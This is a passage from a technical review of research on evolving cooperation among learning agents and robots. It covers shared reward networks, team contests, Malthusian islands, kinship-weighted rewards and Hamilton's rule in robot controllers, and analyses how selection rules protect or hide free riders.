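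Cazenille and colleagues argue that high relatedness can partly make up for such a mismatch. Robots that pass settings to their neighbours may be surrounded by near-copies of themselves, so local help reaches similar robots, as it did when offspring were born beside their parents on the grid. This argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how much relatedness would be needed to offset a mismatch of a given size. Local copying could also make similar robots compete mainly with one another to spread their settings, and in Lehmann and colleagues' analysis such competition can cancel the benefit of helping.

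## Deep reinforcement learning with selective matching and shared reward networks

The evolved robots couldn't learn to stop helping, because their networks stayed fixed for life. In deep reinforcement learning, agents keep learning during play, so an agent that starts out helping can stop long before the program next copies any agents. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019), Wang, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether selection can protect helping in such agents. They tried both selective matching and a form of selection between groups on the same two games.

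### Cleanup and Harvest

Five agents play each 1,000-step episode on a small grid. An agent earns a point for every apple it collects and sees only a 15-by-15 window of squares around itself.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field while waste builds up in a body of water some distance away. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and past a certain level they stop growing. Each episode starts with no apples and none growing, so somebody has to leave the field and clean before anyone can eat, even though cleaning earns no reward itself. The game resembles the orchard with its silted ditch, except that the benefit of the work comes later.

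Harvest requires restraint rather than work. Apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and a stripped patch never recovers. Five agents that pick apples as fast as possible get about 400 in total, and a more patient group gets more. In both games, an agent can also tag another, in which case the tagger loses 1 point and the target loses 50. Agents can use tagging to punish free riders or to fight.

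Hughes and other researchers confirmed that Cleanup is a social dilemma for learning agents, in an earlier test that *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reproduces. The researchers took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small reward for the group's success. A cleaner among four other cleaners did better than an agent in a group where nobody cleaned, but an agent that couldn't clean did even better when the other four agents in its group cleaned.

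### Fast learning, slow evolution

Wang and colleagues ran 500 training episodes at a time, each with five agents drawn from a population of 50. Every agent had a policy network, which chose its actions and learned continuously. A much slower process of copying and mutation changed the agent's learning rate, its exploration setting, and a small reward network. Copies also inherited their parent's learned policy. The program evaluated new agents and networks only after they had played for four million steps, so that it could measure their fitness accurately.

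Fitness was a running average of points per episode. Each new episode had a weight of 1/1000, so the average reflected roughly the last thousand episodes. Points included apples and tagging penalties but not the extra reward from the reward network, so a network couldn't gain copies just by giving its agent a large extra reward.

During learning, an agent's total reward was its points in the game plus an intrinsic reward u, which the reward network calculated as

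u(f) = vᵀσ(Wᵀf + b)

Here f is a list of five numbers, one for each player, with the agent's own number first. The function σ replaces negative values with zero, and W, b and v hold the weights that evolve. The network has two intermediate units, so it has only fourteen weights: ten in W, two in b and two in v. Depending on these weights, another player's success can raise an agent's reward, lower it or leave it unchanged.

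In the backward-looking version, the five numbers describe what each player has recently earned. Each is a fading total that the program updates at every step:

new total = 0.975 × old total + points just earned

Each point in a player's running total loses half its weight in about 27 steps. Without this total, the network would compare players at single moments, when one may have just eaten and another may be about to eat.

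Because the total fades slowly, even a small weight can make an agent very generous. Wang and colleagues discounted future rewards by 1 per cent a step, which makes a companion's apple worth about 29 times the weight that the network puts on the companion's total. A network that added up the companions' totals with a weight of 0.035 would make a companion's apple worth as much to the agent as one of its own.

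The forward-looking version passes each agent's estimate of its own future points to the other agents' reward networks. Each agent already learns this estimate.

### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, each agent has its own reward network and is matched with others at random. The earlier result for random groups suggests this will fail.

The next arrangement keeps the individual networks, but the program ranks agents by cooperativeness and groups those of similar rank. In Cleanup, it ranks an agent by the number of steps on which it chose to clean in the last episode. In Harvest, it compares each agent's return with the average for all players and treats those below average as more cooperative.

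Ranking can create strong assortment even when helpers are rare. If two of the fifty agents clean and the ranking is perfect, both are in the same group, and relatedness (r) is about 0.22. It rises to about 0.47 with three cleaners and to 1 with five. But a single cleaner gets no benefit, because all its companions are selfish.

The last arrangement moves the reward networks into their own population. For each episode, the program draws one reward network and gives it to all five players, who keep their separate policy networks. The program still scores each policy on its own agent's points, but it scores the reward network on the group's total. The program matches players at random, and the groups never play one another.

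The table compares total returns for the backward-looking networks and for agents without a reward network.

| Reward network | Matchmaking | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | By cooperativeness | No better | No better |
| One per agent | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| One per agent | By cooperativeness | Very high | Very high |
| Shared by the group | Random | As high as with matching | As high as with matching |

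In Cleanup, individual networks failed under random matching, which fits the theory. Their moderate gain in Harvest may have occurred because patches are local. An agent that spares a patch can come back and eat from it, so it keeps more of the benefit than a cleaner does.

### Why matching needed a reward network

It's more surprising that matching had no effect by itself, because policies were heritable and matching would have brought the helpful ones together, which is all the theory of assortment requires.

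Learning during play probably explains the difference. Even among four other cleaners, an agent gets more apples by staying in the field, so it learns from its own reward to stop cleaning. This learning is continuous, while copying happens only occasionally. Once all the agents clean equally little, ranking them can no longer favor those that clean more. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) gives a related condition for learners that choose their partners: cooperation can't emerge from an uncooperative start unless the agents differ from one another.

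Learning doesn't alter an agent's reward network, which changes only through copying and mutation. If the network rewards the agent for its companions' apples, cleaning remains rewarding as the agent learns. Agents can therefore differ in generosity for long enough for selective matching to favour the generous ones.

### Why sharing works

In the Price equation, selection within groups depends on differences between group-mates. If all players in an episode share the same reward network, the within-group term for that network is zero. All variation in reward networks is then between groups, so F is 1 and the condition bF > c becomes b > c. A generous network spreads whenever groups that use it collect more points than groups that use other networks.

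The robot clones had the same protection but were identical in every part, whereas Wang and colleagues cloned only the reward network and let the policies vary.

Sharing a reward network seems to matter more than scoring it on the group's total. When five players have the same network, its average score per player is a fifth of the group's total. A program that scored the network on one randomly chosen player's points would, on average, rank networks in the same order, though with more noise. The experiment doesn't separate the two changes, because Wang and colleagues never scored individual reward networks on the group's total. In theory that combination would also favour generosity, but less efficiently, since each network would account for only part of the total. Floreano and colleagues saw this kind of inefficiency when they selected colonies of unrelated robots.

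Selection within groups could still act on the rest of the agent, because the program copied policies, learning rates and exploration settings according to individual points. An agent that stayed in the field while others cleaned therefore left more copies. Those copies then kept learning with a network that rewarded them for their companions' apples. The groups still reached high returns, so learning apparently restored cleaning at least as fast as copying removed it.

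This balance might not always hold. An agent with a very low learning rate could keep a selfish habit regardless of its reward network, and the learning rate evolved based on individual points. A developer who uses shared reward networks could hold the learning rate constant or monitor whether it falls.

Du and colleagues describe the successful version as a model of multilevel selection and call its success "an expected result", since selection on individual fitness doesn't produce altruism on its own. Joel Leibo is an author of both papers, so this isn't an independent assessment. It also doesn't address whether selection could keep up with agents that learn, which the older theory hadn't settled.

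### How the groups reached their returns

The forward-looking networks did worse than the backward-looking ones and gave less stable returns. Agents that shared a forward-looking network still did better than agents without one. Wang and colleagues suggest that these networks are useless until the agents have learned to predict their own points well, whereas past points are accurate from the start.

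Looking ahead may not itself be the problem. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, replaced each agent's return with a combination of all players' later points, calculated from the rest of the episode. Their formula rewarded both high returns for others and equal returns. In Cleanup and Harvest, their agents collected more in total and shared it more equally than ordinary learners or agents with a backward-looking dislike of inequality. These agents didn't depend on estimates of other players' prospects, which fits Wang and colleagues' explanation.

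In Harvest, shared backward-looking networks produced very equal returns and relatively little tagging. Agents with individual or forward-looking networks tagged one another more, and forward-looking networks also tended to produce less equal returns. In Cleanup, tagging was rarer overall, but equality was lower and less stable even when the group did well, since a group can collect many apples while some members clean and others eat.

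The most successful groups in Wang and colleagues' version of Harvest more likely preserved the apples by limiting their own harvesting than by removing one another. Tagging in that version imposed only a fine, and these groups did little of it. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes a different version, in which a tagged agent leaves the game for a while. Learners there preserve the apples by removing one another, and those still in play harvest what grows back.

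The evolved weights also differed between games. In Cleanup, one of the two weights in v ended near zero, so the network's output depended mostly on a single intermediate unit. Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for an agent to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both weights were large but had opposite signs. Such a network can reward an agent when its group is eating and reduce that reward when the group eats too fast. Wang and colleagues argue that a designer couldn't have predicted these differences, which is a reason to evolve the weights instead of choosing them by hand.

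### What the matching program has to know

Matching by cooperativeness requires an honest signal of who helps. Wang and colleagues developed shared reward networks partly because, as they point out, agents in these games can't normally observe such a signal. The training program could count cleaning steps only because it had access to every action. The researchers also had to design a separate measure of helping for each game, and neither is perfect. In Cleanup, an agent might fake the signal by using the cleaning action where there is no waste. In Harvest, a greedy agent moves up the cooperativeness ranking when another agent tags it and it loses 50 points.

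But the signal may not have to be complete. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) let 30 learning agents choose partners for a Prisoner's Dilemma. When agents knew only how others had treated them personally, exploitation became the most common outcome. When one randomly chosen bystander also saw each game, over 90 per cent of games eventually ended in mutual cooperation. This shows that a little information can be enough, but the bystanders always saw the true actions, so the result doesn't show whether unreliable information would also work.

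### When agents can't see each other's rewards

Sharing a network avoids the need to identify helpers, but the network still takes every player's points or expected points as input. Wang and colleagues assumed that agents knew one another's rewards perfectly, and acknowledged that agents in real systems typically don't.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removed that assumption in the same games. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does. During training it also receives its companions' observations and actions, and it applies the same model to them to estimate what it would have earned in their place. For example, an agent that has eaten apples can tell that a companion eating one has just earned a point. The agent then uses these estimates in an ordinary social reward, such as one that adds companions' gains or penalises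 inequality.

In Cleanup, agents that used these estimates collected about as much as agents that saw true rewards. In Harvest, the best of them collected twice as much as ordinary learners and ate their apples four times later on average. Agents with true rewards collected still more, but nearly all of the extra went to a single agent. The method also worked when two of the five Cleanup agents valued apples twice as highly as the rest, which made agents misjudge what their companions gained.

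Mohamed and colleagues tuned the strength of each social reward and didn't copy agents according to their scores. Their result therefore shows that agents can learn to help without seeing others' rewards, but not whether a generous reward would survive selection. Testing that would require putting their estimates into an evolving reward network, whether shared or not.

Their experiment also suggests that selecting reward networks on the group's total return could favour unequal groups. The highest total in Cleanup, 1,530 apples, came from agents that saw and valued one another's true rewards. Two of the five did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Agents that combined estimated rewards, a dislike of inequality and a forward-looking term collected about 12 per cent fewer apples, but each did about a fifth of the cleaning and got about a fifth of the apples. A program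 that selected networks on total return and also copied policies by individual points would tend to delete the policies that had learned to clean.

In 2019, Wang and colleagues' shared reward networks matched the hand-designed inequality-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues, but a later result makes that comparison less settled. When Mohamed and colleagues gave seven Harvest agents inequality aversion and access to true rewards, the group averaged −1,935 points, because the agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. Mohamed and colleagues used a different learning method and a larger group than Wang and colleagues, so their result doesn't overturn the earlier finding. But it suggests that a hand-designed preference can fail badly when conditions change, which supports the case for evolving it.

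### Changing partners

The program gave policies new companions and a new reward network for each episode. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't the standard case of multilevel selection, where the lower-level units stay together in a group that succeeds or fails. They compare a reward network to a cultural norm, which can spread between groups without the people who first held it.

The constant mixing helps because a reward network has to work with many different policies. But it also prevents the program from preserving a successful combination, as in Floreano and colleagues' colonies of unrelated robots. If one policy cleans well and another harvests well beside it, the program may never group them again.

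Sharing a network also means that no group can contain players with different social preferences. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) reports that agents learned more general and better-performing policies when trained in populations with varied preferences, and suggests that evolution might favour such variety. This is still a conjecture because the researchers sampled the preferences instead of letting them evolve. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) describes populations of 30 agents, with each agent's concern for others drawn from a bell curve. The mixed population with the greatest average concern for others had the highest total return, but a small proportion of its agents received most of it.

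### The missing invasion test

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, mutation could produce selfish reward networks, but all five players in an episode shared the same network. A selfish network was therefore never mixed with generous ones, and its group did badly. The experiment shows that generous groups outscore selfish ones. It does not show whether a generous group can resist a selfish member, because Wang and colleagues did not introduce an agent with a fixed selfish reward into a population of helpers.

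The earlier Cleanup test suggests that it couldn't. An agent that never cleaned earned more among four cleaners than a cleaner did in the same position. If the program selected agents by their individual points and copied this agent's selfish reward along with it, the theory predicts that the agent would spread through random groups. A developer can prevent this during training by giving every player the shared network, but not once the agents meet agents trained by someone else.

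Part of the test already exists in Melting Pot, a set of standard scenarios for evaluating groups of learning agents. In one Cleanup scenario in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), four trained agents play with three bots that only eat. In another, three trained agents join four others that do all the cleaning, and the right choice is to eat. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes a good response to the free riders, in which all four trained agents clean at once so that more apples grow than the three bots can eat before the cleaners get back. But the trained agents can do well in this scenario while the bots do better, and because no program copies the players, the scenario can't show which type would spread.

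Experiments with selfish *learners* are more encouraging, though they pose an easier problem. In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Ren and Zeng let agents choose both their strategy and which neighbours to play. Cooperation fell at first, but some cooperators remained and later led defectors to cooperate. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) reports that an agent that always cooperated was "easily exploited" by an ordinary learner in simple two-player games. When the agent could switch between a cooperative and a defecting policy, it got the ordinary learner to cooperate at a high rate. An agent with a fixed selfish reward might also cooperate if its partners made selfish behaviour less rewarding, but shared reward networks don't by themselves give partners a way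 to do that.

There seems to be no direct replication of the shared-network experiment. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) also evolved rewards for deep reinforcement learning agents, but its program discarded the reward signals that scored worst on goals the researchers had set, so an agent's own points didn't determine which rewards survived. To test whether selfish agents can invade, researchers would need to mix a few agents with a fixed selfish reward into a population that shares a reward network, copy agents along with their rewards according to individual points, and track each type's share of the population over many rounds.

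## Deep reinforcement learning with contests between teams

The groups that shared a reward network never played one another, and the program still chose which policies to copy by their individual points. A developer can instead set teams against each other and score every member by the result of the match. Like scoring agents by their group's average, this removes selection within groups, because teammates always get the same score.

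A free rider then has no advantage over a helper, but it can still remain in the population for a long time because one member often has little effect on the result compared with luck.

### How a large team hides a free rider

To decide which agents to copy, the program must estimate each agent's strength from many matches with different team-mates. Under random matchmaking, an agent's team-mates and opponents are equally good on average, so an agent that weakens its teams wins fewer than half its matches in the long run. Detecting this takes more matches when teams are larger.

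Programs often measure strength with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A team rated D points below its opponents wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Suppose a free rider's rating is 100 points below a helper's, all the other players are helpers, and a team's rating is the average of its members' ratings. One free rider then lowers its team's rating by 100 points divided by the team size. The last column of the table gives the number of matches after which the free rider's shortfall in wins is twice the typical chance error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck.

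| Members per team | Chance of winning with one free rider | Matches needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0% | 50 |
| 2 | 42.9% | 200 |
| 5 | 47.1% | 1,200 |
| 10 | 48.6% | 4,800 |
| 50 | 49.7% | 120,000 |

If the program compares a free rider with a helper after 1,000 matches each, the free rider has the better record in less than one in a thousand comparisons when teams have two members, about a quarter when they have ten, and about 45 per cent when they have fifty. Selection still favours helpers, but free riders will remain if mutation or learning produces them faster than these comparisons remove them.

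The dilution is milder if members' ratings add up instead of averaging out. A free rider then lowers its team's rating by 100 points whatever the team's size, although the total variation in the other players' strengths also grows with team size. If their ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points, detecting the free rider takes about 175 matches in teams of ten and nearly 700 in teams of fifty. A developer would have to find out whether adding or averaging ratings better describes a given task.

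### Capture the flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained a population of 30 agents to play a version of the video game Quake III Arena. In each game, two teams of two tried to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes won.

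For each match, the program picked one agent at random, picked three more with a preference for similar ratings, and split the four at random into two teams. This brought agents of similar strength into the same match, but it wouldn't protect helpers through assortment. A helper would need a team-mate better than its opponents to win more often, but its opponents would be as helpful on average as its team-mate.

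During play, each agent learned from its own table of rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as capturing a flag or seeing a team-mate capture one. The program chose which agents to copy based only on winning. From time to time it estimated the chance that a team of two copies of one agent would beat two copies of another, with 70 per cent as the threshold for replacement. A replaced agent took on the stronger one's policy, reward table and learning settings, and the program occasionally made small changes to the rewards and settings.

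Comparing teams made up of copies of each agent makes a weak agent easier to spot. Jaderberg and colleagues treated a team's rating as the sum of its members' ratings, so a gap of 100 points between two agents becomes 200 between teams of two copies each, and the weaker side's estimated chance of winning falls from 36 to 24 per cent. The program calculated these chances from ratings the agents had earned in mixed teams, rather than by playing matches between the teams of copies. The estimates could therefore be wrong when a job needs only one member. An agent that never defends might earn a good rating beside team-mates that do, but two copies of it would leave their base undefended.

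The agents did learn to work together. Jaderberg and colleagues tested pairs of identical agents on a version of the game without opponents, which the agents hadn't trained on.

| Training method | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Playing against itself, with hand-set rewards | 9 |
| Population, with hand-set rewards | 14 |
| Population, with evolved rewards | 23 |
| Population, with evolved rewards and a network that works at two timescales | 37 |

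Letting contests select the rewards raised the number of flags from 14 to 23, with no other change. The full agents also played well with partners they had never met. In a tournament with 40 human players, humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a partner, and their estimated chance of winning was then 5 per cent.

### Simulated soccer

*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) used a similar method for two-a-side soccer with simulated physics. For each match, the program drew all four players uniformly at random from a population of 32 agents. A match ended at the first goal or after 45 seconds.

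The program replaced an agent if its expected win rate against another, randomly chosen agent was below 47 per cent, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 21 points. The replaced agent received the other's network weights and, with a probability of one half for each, its learning settings and reward weights. Liu and colleagues calculated a team's rating as the average of its members' ratings, so an agent rated 21 points below the other players lowers a mixed team's chance of winning by only about 1.5 percentage points. Because the results were noisy, a single match could change a rating by no more than a tenth of a point.

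Agents got rewards for goals and for two simpler things, running towards the ball and moving it towards the opponents' goal. Early in training, both team-mates chased the ball. As the program copied winning agents, the reward for running towards the ball lost weight relative to the others, and players spread out. Passes of more than ten metres became as common as interceptions over that distance.

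Liu and colleagues also set up a test in which two opponents blocked the way and a team-mate stood free on one side or the other. Early in training, the agent with the ball tried to dribble through. Over 100 episodes, its team completed 0 passes when the team-mate was on one side and 31 when the team-mate was on the other. Later in training, the same agent's team completed 76 and 56, respectively.

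Selecting agents by team results had thus shifted them from a crude individual reward towards one that served the team. The experiment also exposed a weakness of ratings. Among three of the trained teams, A won or drew 59.7 per cent of its matches against B, B did so in 71.1 per cent against C, and C did so in 65.3 per cent against A. When results form a circle like this, an agent's rating depends on which opponents are common.

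### Adding a dilemma inside the team

Neither experiment tested prosocial agents against selfish ones in a social dilemma within the team. A soccer player that passes gives up the ball but loses no fitness, because both team-mates get the same result. Both experiments also used teams of two, where a free rider is easiest to detect.

A dilemma would arise if the program counted individual points as well as results. Suppose that random teams of ten from the orchard compete, and that each agent's fitness is its fruit plus a prize if its team wins. An agent that clears the ditch loses half a point on balance. If a helper raises its team's chance of winning by 1.4 percentage points, as in the table for teams of ten, helping increases its fitness only if the prize is above about 35 points, seven times what an agent gets from fruit when everyone helps. If a helper raised the chance by ten percentage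 points, a prize of just over 5 would be enough. A developer who adds individual points to a team contest, perhaps to make learning faster, can therefore easily bring back the free rider's advantage.

### Islands whose populations grow

In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2019), groups change size instead of playing one another. The title refers to Thomas Malthus's claim that rising incomes make populations grow. The program divides 960 individuals among islands, each running its own copy of the environment. Each individual belongs to a species, whose members share one neural network that learns from all their rewards.

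For each species, the program keeps a weight for every island and turns these weights into probabilities of assigning a member there. After each episode it changes the weights. Leaving out a term that keeps a few individuals on poor islands, the rule is

change in an island's weight = α × m × (f − f̄)

where α sets the speed, m is the share of the species assigned to that island, f is the average return of the species' members there, and f̄ is the species' average return over all islands. A species therefore moves towards the islands where its own members earn more than usual.

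The orchard's two groups show how this rule differs from selection between groups. The first island has 8 helpers and 2 selfish agents, and the second has 2 helpers and 8 selfish agents. Helpers earn 4 points on the first island and 1 on the second, for an average of 3.4, so their weight for the first island rises by α × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48α. Selfish agents earn 5 and 2, for an average of 2.6, so their weight for the first island rises by α × 0.2 × 2.4 = 0.48α, and both species move there at the same rate.

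The share of helpers then falls on both islands, because each gains or loses equal numbers of the two types. The share in the whole population stays at 0.50, because the program fixes the size of each species. With the same starting groups, that share rose to 0.57 when the program copied agents in proportion to their points. Leibo and colleagues describe their rule as a model of migration because one island can grow only if others shrink. The program never copies an island as a unit, and selfish agents move to islands where helpers have made life better.

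Leibo and colleagues designed the method to promote exploration and division of labour, and it did well at both. In one game, agents play larval clams that can settle anywhere but can't move afterwards. Learners that trained alone settled at once, and a curiosity bonus didn't reliably prevent this. On crowded islands, clams that settled too close together earned nothing, so agents swam further and found rich feeding places, which they kept using when tested alone. Agents on islands with a fixed population of 32 also found the food, but less consistently, and later went back to settling early.

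The other game has two types of shrub that suppress each other's growth, and agents earn more by eating the same type repeatedly. An agent that specialises in one type therefore clears space for the other. With 60 islands, four species of 240 individuals each earned more per head and in total than a single species of 960, because the single species' network had to represent both specialisms and decide when to use each.

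One version of this game comes close to a dilemma within the group. The common shrub gives at most 8 points a meal and the rare one up to 250, so agents that eat the common shrub make room for a food that gives others far more points. But species sizes are fixed, so agents with high scores can't replace those with low scores by leaving more copies. The good results therefore don't show that the less rewarding role would survive ordinary copying by individual score.

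### Choosing teams with a learned model

All the team contests described so far left the choice of team-mates largely to chance. Rajbhandari, Dasgupta and Sofge (2025), in *Transformer Guided Coevolution*, trained a model called BERTeam to choose them. Just as some language models learn to fill in missing words in sentences, BERTeam learns from winning teams to predict which agents should complete a partial team.

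The BERTeam model chose pairs of agents to play a simulated capture-the-flag game with boats. It had 50 learning agents to choose from and could use the same agent twice, so there were 1,275 possible teams. Based on their behaviour, 36 agents were mainly defenders and 14 were mainly attackers. Random selection would pair a defender with an attacker about 40 per cent of the time, but BERTeam did so about 75 per cent of the time. When the agents trained in the same way, BERTeam's teams had an expected Elo rating of 919, compared with 817 for teams from an earlier selection method. This difference gives BERTeam's teams about a 64 per cent chance of winning. Differences in team strength explained only about a quarter of the variation in how often BERTeam chose each team.

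A model that chooses teammates could protect helpers by learning to put them together. But it learns from wins and losses, so credit for each member's contribution is diluted, as it is in a rating system. Rajbhandari and colleagues addressed this by treating one member of each team as its captain. The model chose the other member to suit the captain, and the result changed only the captain's fitness. They reasoned that the other member's record would depend too much on a captain who hadn't been chosen to suit it.

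This may be a good way to find specialists, but it could overrate a free rider. A selfish captain would get a partner that has tended to win alongside it, perhaps by doing the work of both, and the captain would get all the credit. The experiment couldn't reveal this because Rajbhandari and colleagues assumed that an agent's own rewards generally rise when its team wins. They suggest that a poor match between individual rewards and team wins may be one reason why the learned teams were weaker than the best scripted ones.

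### Scoring a group by its weakest member

A developer can also make one member's failure count for more. Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze (2025), in *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member*, gave every agent in a group of four the score of the member that ended up with the least food. They compared this rule with giving everyone the group's average or highest score. The groups didn't play one another, but all members received the same score, as in a team contest.

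Suppose four agents finish with 10, 8, 6 and 2 pieces of food. The average is 6.5 and the minimum is 2. If the richest agent gives three pieces to the poorest, the average doesn't change, but the minimum rises to 5. Scoring by the minimum therefore rewards sharing even when the group collects no more food.

Schossau and colleagues evolved populations of 100 agents for 50,000 generations and repeated each condition 40 times. Agents could collect food, hand it over and signal to one another. Each group was either four clones or four agents drawn at random. Clones scored by the average or the minimum collected the most food, with no significant difference between the two rules, but they shared it much more equally under the minimum. Random groups also shared more equally under the minimum than under the other two rules, though less equally than clones did.

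Schossau and colleagues conclude that the rule makes groups fairer without making them less efficient, and the foraging results support this for clones. They also claim an advantage over purely selfish strategies, but all three rules gave group-mates the same score, so the experiment didn't test what happens when each agent is scored on its own food.

The rule could expose a free rider that averaging would hide. In a group of fifty equal foragers, one idle agent lowers the average by 2 per cent but lowers the minimum to zero. However, improvements by most members don't change the score, which could slow selection for better foraging. The score also depends on how much food each agent holds at the end, not how much it gathered. If group-mates learned to feed an idle agent, the score would recover, and the idle agent would receive as much fitness as the agents that fed it. Schossau and colleagues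 leave open how the rule would work in groups that include selfish policies.

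## Rewards weighted by kinship and the choice of partners

When a program gives every member of a team the same score, each agent has an equal stake in all of its teammates. In nature, sisters have a larger stake in each other than cousins do. Some researchers have built graded stakes like these into the rewards that agents learn from. Others have let agents choose their own partners, so that assortment results from the agents' own behavior.

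### Rewards weighted by similarity

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each learning agent a genotype, a string of digits that stand for gene variants. The similarity h of two agents is the share of positions at which their strings match. The genotypes 1111 and 1110 match at three positions out of four, so h is 0.75. Agent i then learns from the reward

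rᵢ* = rᵢ + Σ h(i, j) rⱼ

where rᵢ is its own payoff and the sum runs over all the other agents j. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where helping costs c and gives the partner b, helping changes this reward by hb − c. An agent therefore does better by helping if c/b is below h, which is Hamilton's rule with similarity in place of relatedness.

In the first experiment, genotypes had six genes with two variants each, and one agent carried each of the 64 possible genotypes. Every agent played every other agent. An agent could tell its opponents apart and learned separately how to treat each one, but it saw neither their genotypes nor their past moves. At each of the three cost ratios that Rosseau and colleagues report, cooperation began where h exceeded c/b. Agents that learned only from their own payoffs all defected. Under the formula, helping raises an agent's reward exactly when hb exceeds c, so the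 result mainly confirms that simple learners can find the better action.

The second experiment removed recognition, so each agent had to treat all its opponents alike. There were eight communities of eight agents, each community with its own three-gene genotype. Agents had nine neighbours on average, mostly from their own community when mixing was low. If communities were as closed as possible, seven of an agent's nine neighbours would share its genotype. The average similarity to a neighbour would then be 0.87, and helping should be worthwhile once b/c exceeds about 1.15. With no community structure, the average similarity would be 0.49 and the threshold about 2. As expected, agents cooperated more when mixing was low or b/c was high. Some agents also cooperated without the weighted reward, so it doesn't explain all the cooperation.

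### Why similarity is not relatedness

Two random genotypes match at half their positions if each gene has two equally common variants. Strangers therefore count as 0.5 related, and agents help them whenever b is more than twice c. In Hamilton's rule, the relatedness of strangers is zero. This is because help given to random members of a population benefits both variants of a gene in proportion to how common they already are, so it doesn't change their proportions.

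To correct this, we can measure similarity from the population's average, h̄, instead of from zero:

r = (h − h̄) / (1 − h̄)

This gives an r of 0 for an average pair and 1 for identical genotypes. In the 64-agent game, h̄ is 0.5, so r is 2h − 1.

| Matching genes | Agents at this distance | h | Corrected r | b/c at which the reward favours helping | b/c at which selection would |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
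| 6 | 1 (the agent itself) | 1.00 | 1.00 | above 1 | above 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.67 | above 1.2 | above 1.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.67 | 0.33 | above 1.5 | above 3 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.00 | above 2 | never |
| 2 | 15 | 0.33 | −0.33 | above 3 | never |
| 1 | 6 | 0.17 | −0.67 | above 6 | never |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 | −1.00 | never | never |

The last column assumes that agents share the gene for helping about as often as they share their other genes.

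More variants per gene would shrink the error, since strangers match at only a tenth of their positions if each gene has ten equally common variants. But the error would return whenever the population became more uniform. Rosseau and colleagues plan to extend their work to a survival game that starts from a single genotype and lets it mutate. Nearly every pair would begin with h close to 1, so agents would treat the whole population as close family.

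Rosseau and colleagues expect scarcity to make agents more selective, because when food is short, giving it to a distant relative leaves less for a closer one. In their example, type A shares 60 per cent of its genes with types B and C, which share only 20 per cent with each other. If scarcity limits cooperation to pairs above 50 per cent, A cooperates with both while B and C fight each other. The expectation is reasonable, but the network games had no scarcity, and scarcity might not raise the threshold to the level in the last column.

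### When the reward itself can change

An over-generous reward isn't a fault if a developer only wants agents that cooperate, but it becomes one when the program copies agents according to their own payoffs and the reward can mutate, as the weight w can in the orchard. In both experiments, no agents reproduced and all kept the same reward formula throughout.

Suppose c is 1 and b is 2.5 in the 64-agent game. Each agent then exchanges help with the 41 others that match it at three or more genes, and earns 61.5 points. If one agent's formula mutates so that it values only its own payoff, while its genotype stays the same, it stops helping. The 41 others go on helping it, because their rewards still include its payoff and their similarity to it hasn't changed. The mutant earns 102.5 points, so the program makes more copies of it, each with the selfish formula and the same helpful neighbours.

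A fixed reward therefore makes agents help but does not make selection favour helping. In the simulation by Taylor-Davies and colleagues, parents received no reward for feeding their young, so the behaviour could last only if selection favoured it. Rosseau and colleagues' survival game would add reproduction, but mutations would change an agent's genotype, not the reward formula that uses it.

### Hamilton's rule in robot controllers

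Engineers have also turned Hamilton's rule into a test that a robot applies before it acts. In *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler and Egerstedt, 2025), a robot accepts a cost C to its own progress if doing so gives another robot a benefit B such that rB ≥ C, where r is the importance of the other robot's task divided by the importance of its own.

This r has little to do with kinship. It can exceed 1, which is an agent's relatedness to its own copy and the highest relatedness possible. It is also asymmetric, because if one robot weights another by 4, the second weights the first by a quarter. Multiplying both sides of the rule by the first robot's importance turns the rule into a comparison of weighted gains and losses, so the robots in effect serve one weighted team objective.

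Butler and Egerstedt simulated two robots that had to swap places and would normally block each other. Following the rule let them get past each other, and when one had the less important task, it backed up to let the other through. In a simulation of eight robots, the researchers gave one robot an importance of a million, another a thousand and the rest 1, and the others moved out of the first robot's way. Butler and Egerstedt also proved that if all robots follow the rule and influence one another, movement away from one goal is always offset by movement towards others, weighted by importance.

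Butler, Certório and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism*, made the same ratio part of the robots' goals instead of a test. Each of four robots exploring a hazardous area adds its team-mates' utilities to its own, weighting each by the team-mate's value divided by its own. A robot worth 15 therefore gives a team-mate worth 40 a weight of about 2.7. Because each robot's utility already multiplies its risk by its value, a given danger to the team-mate counts about seven times as much in the combined objective as the same danger to the robot itself.

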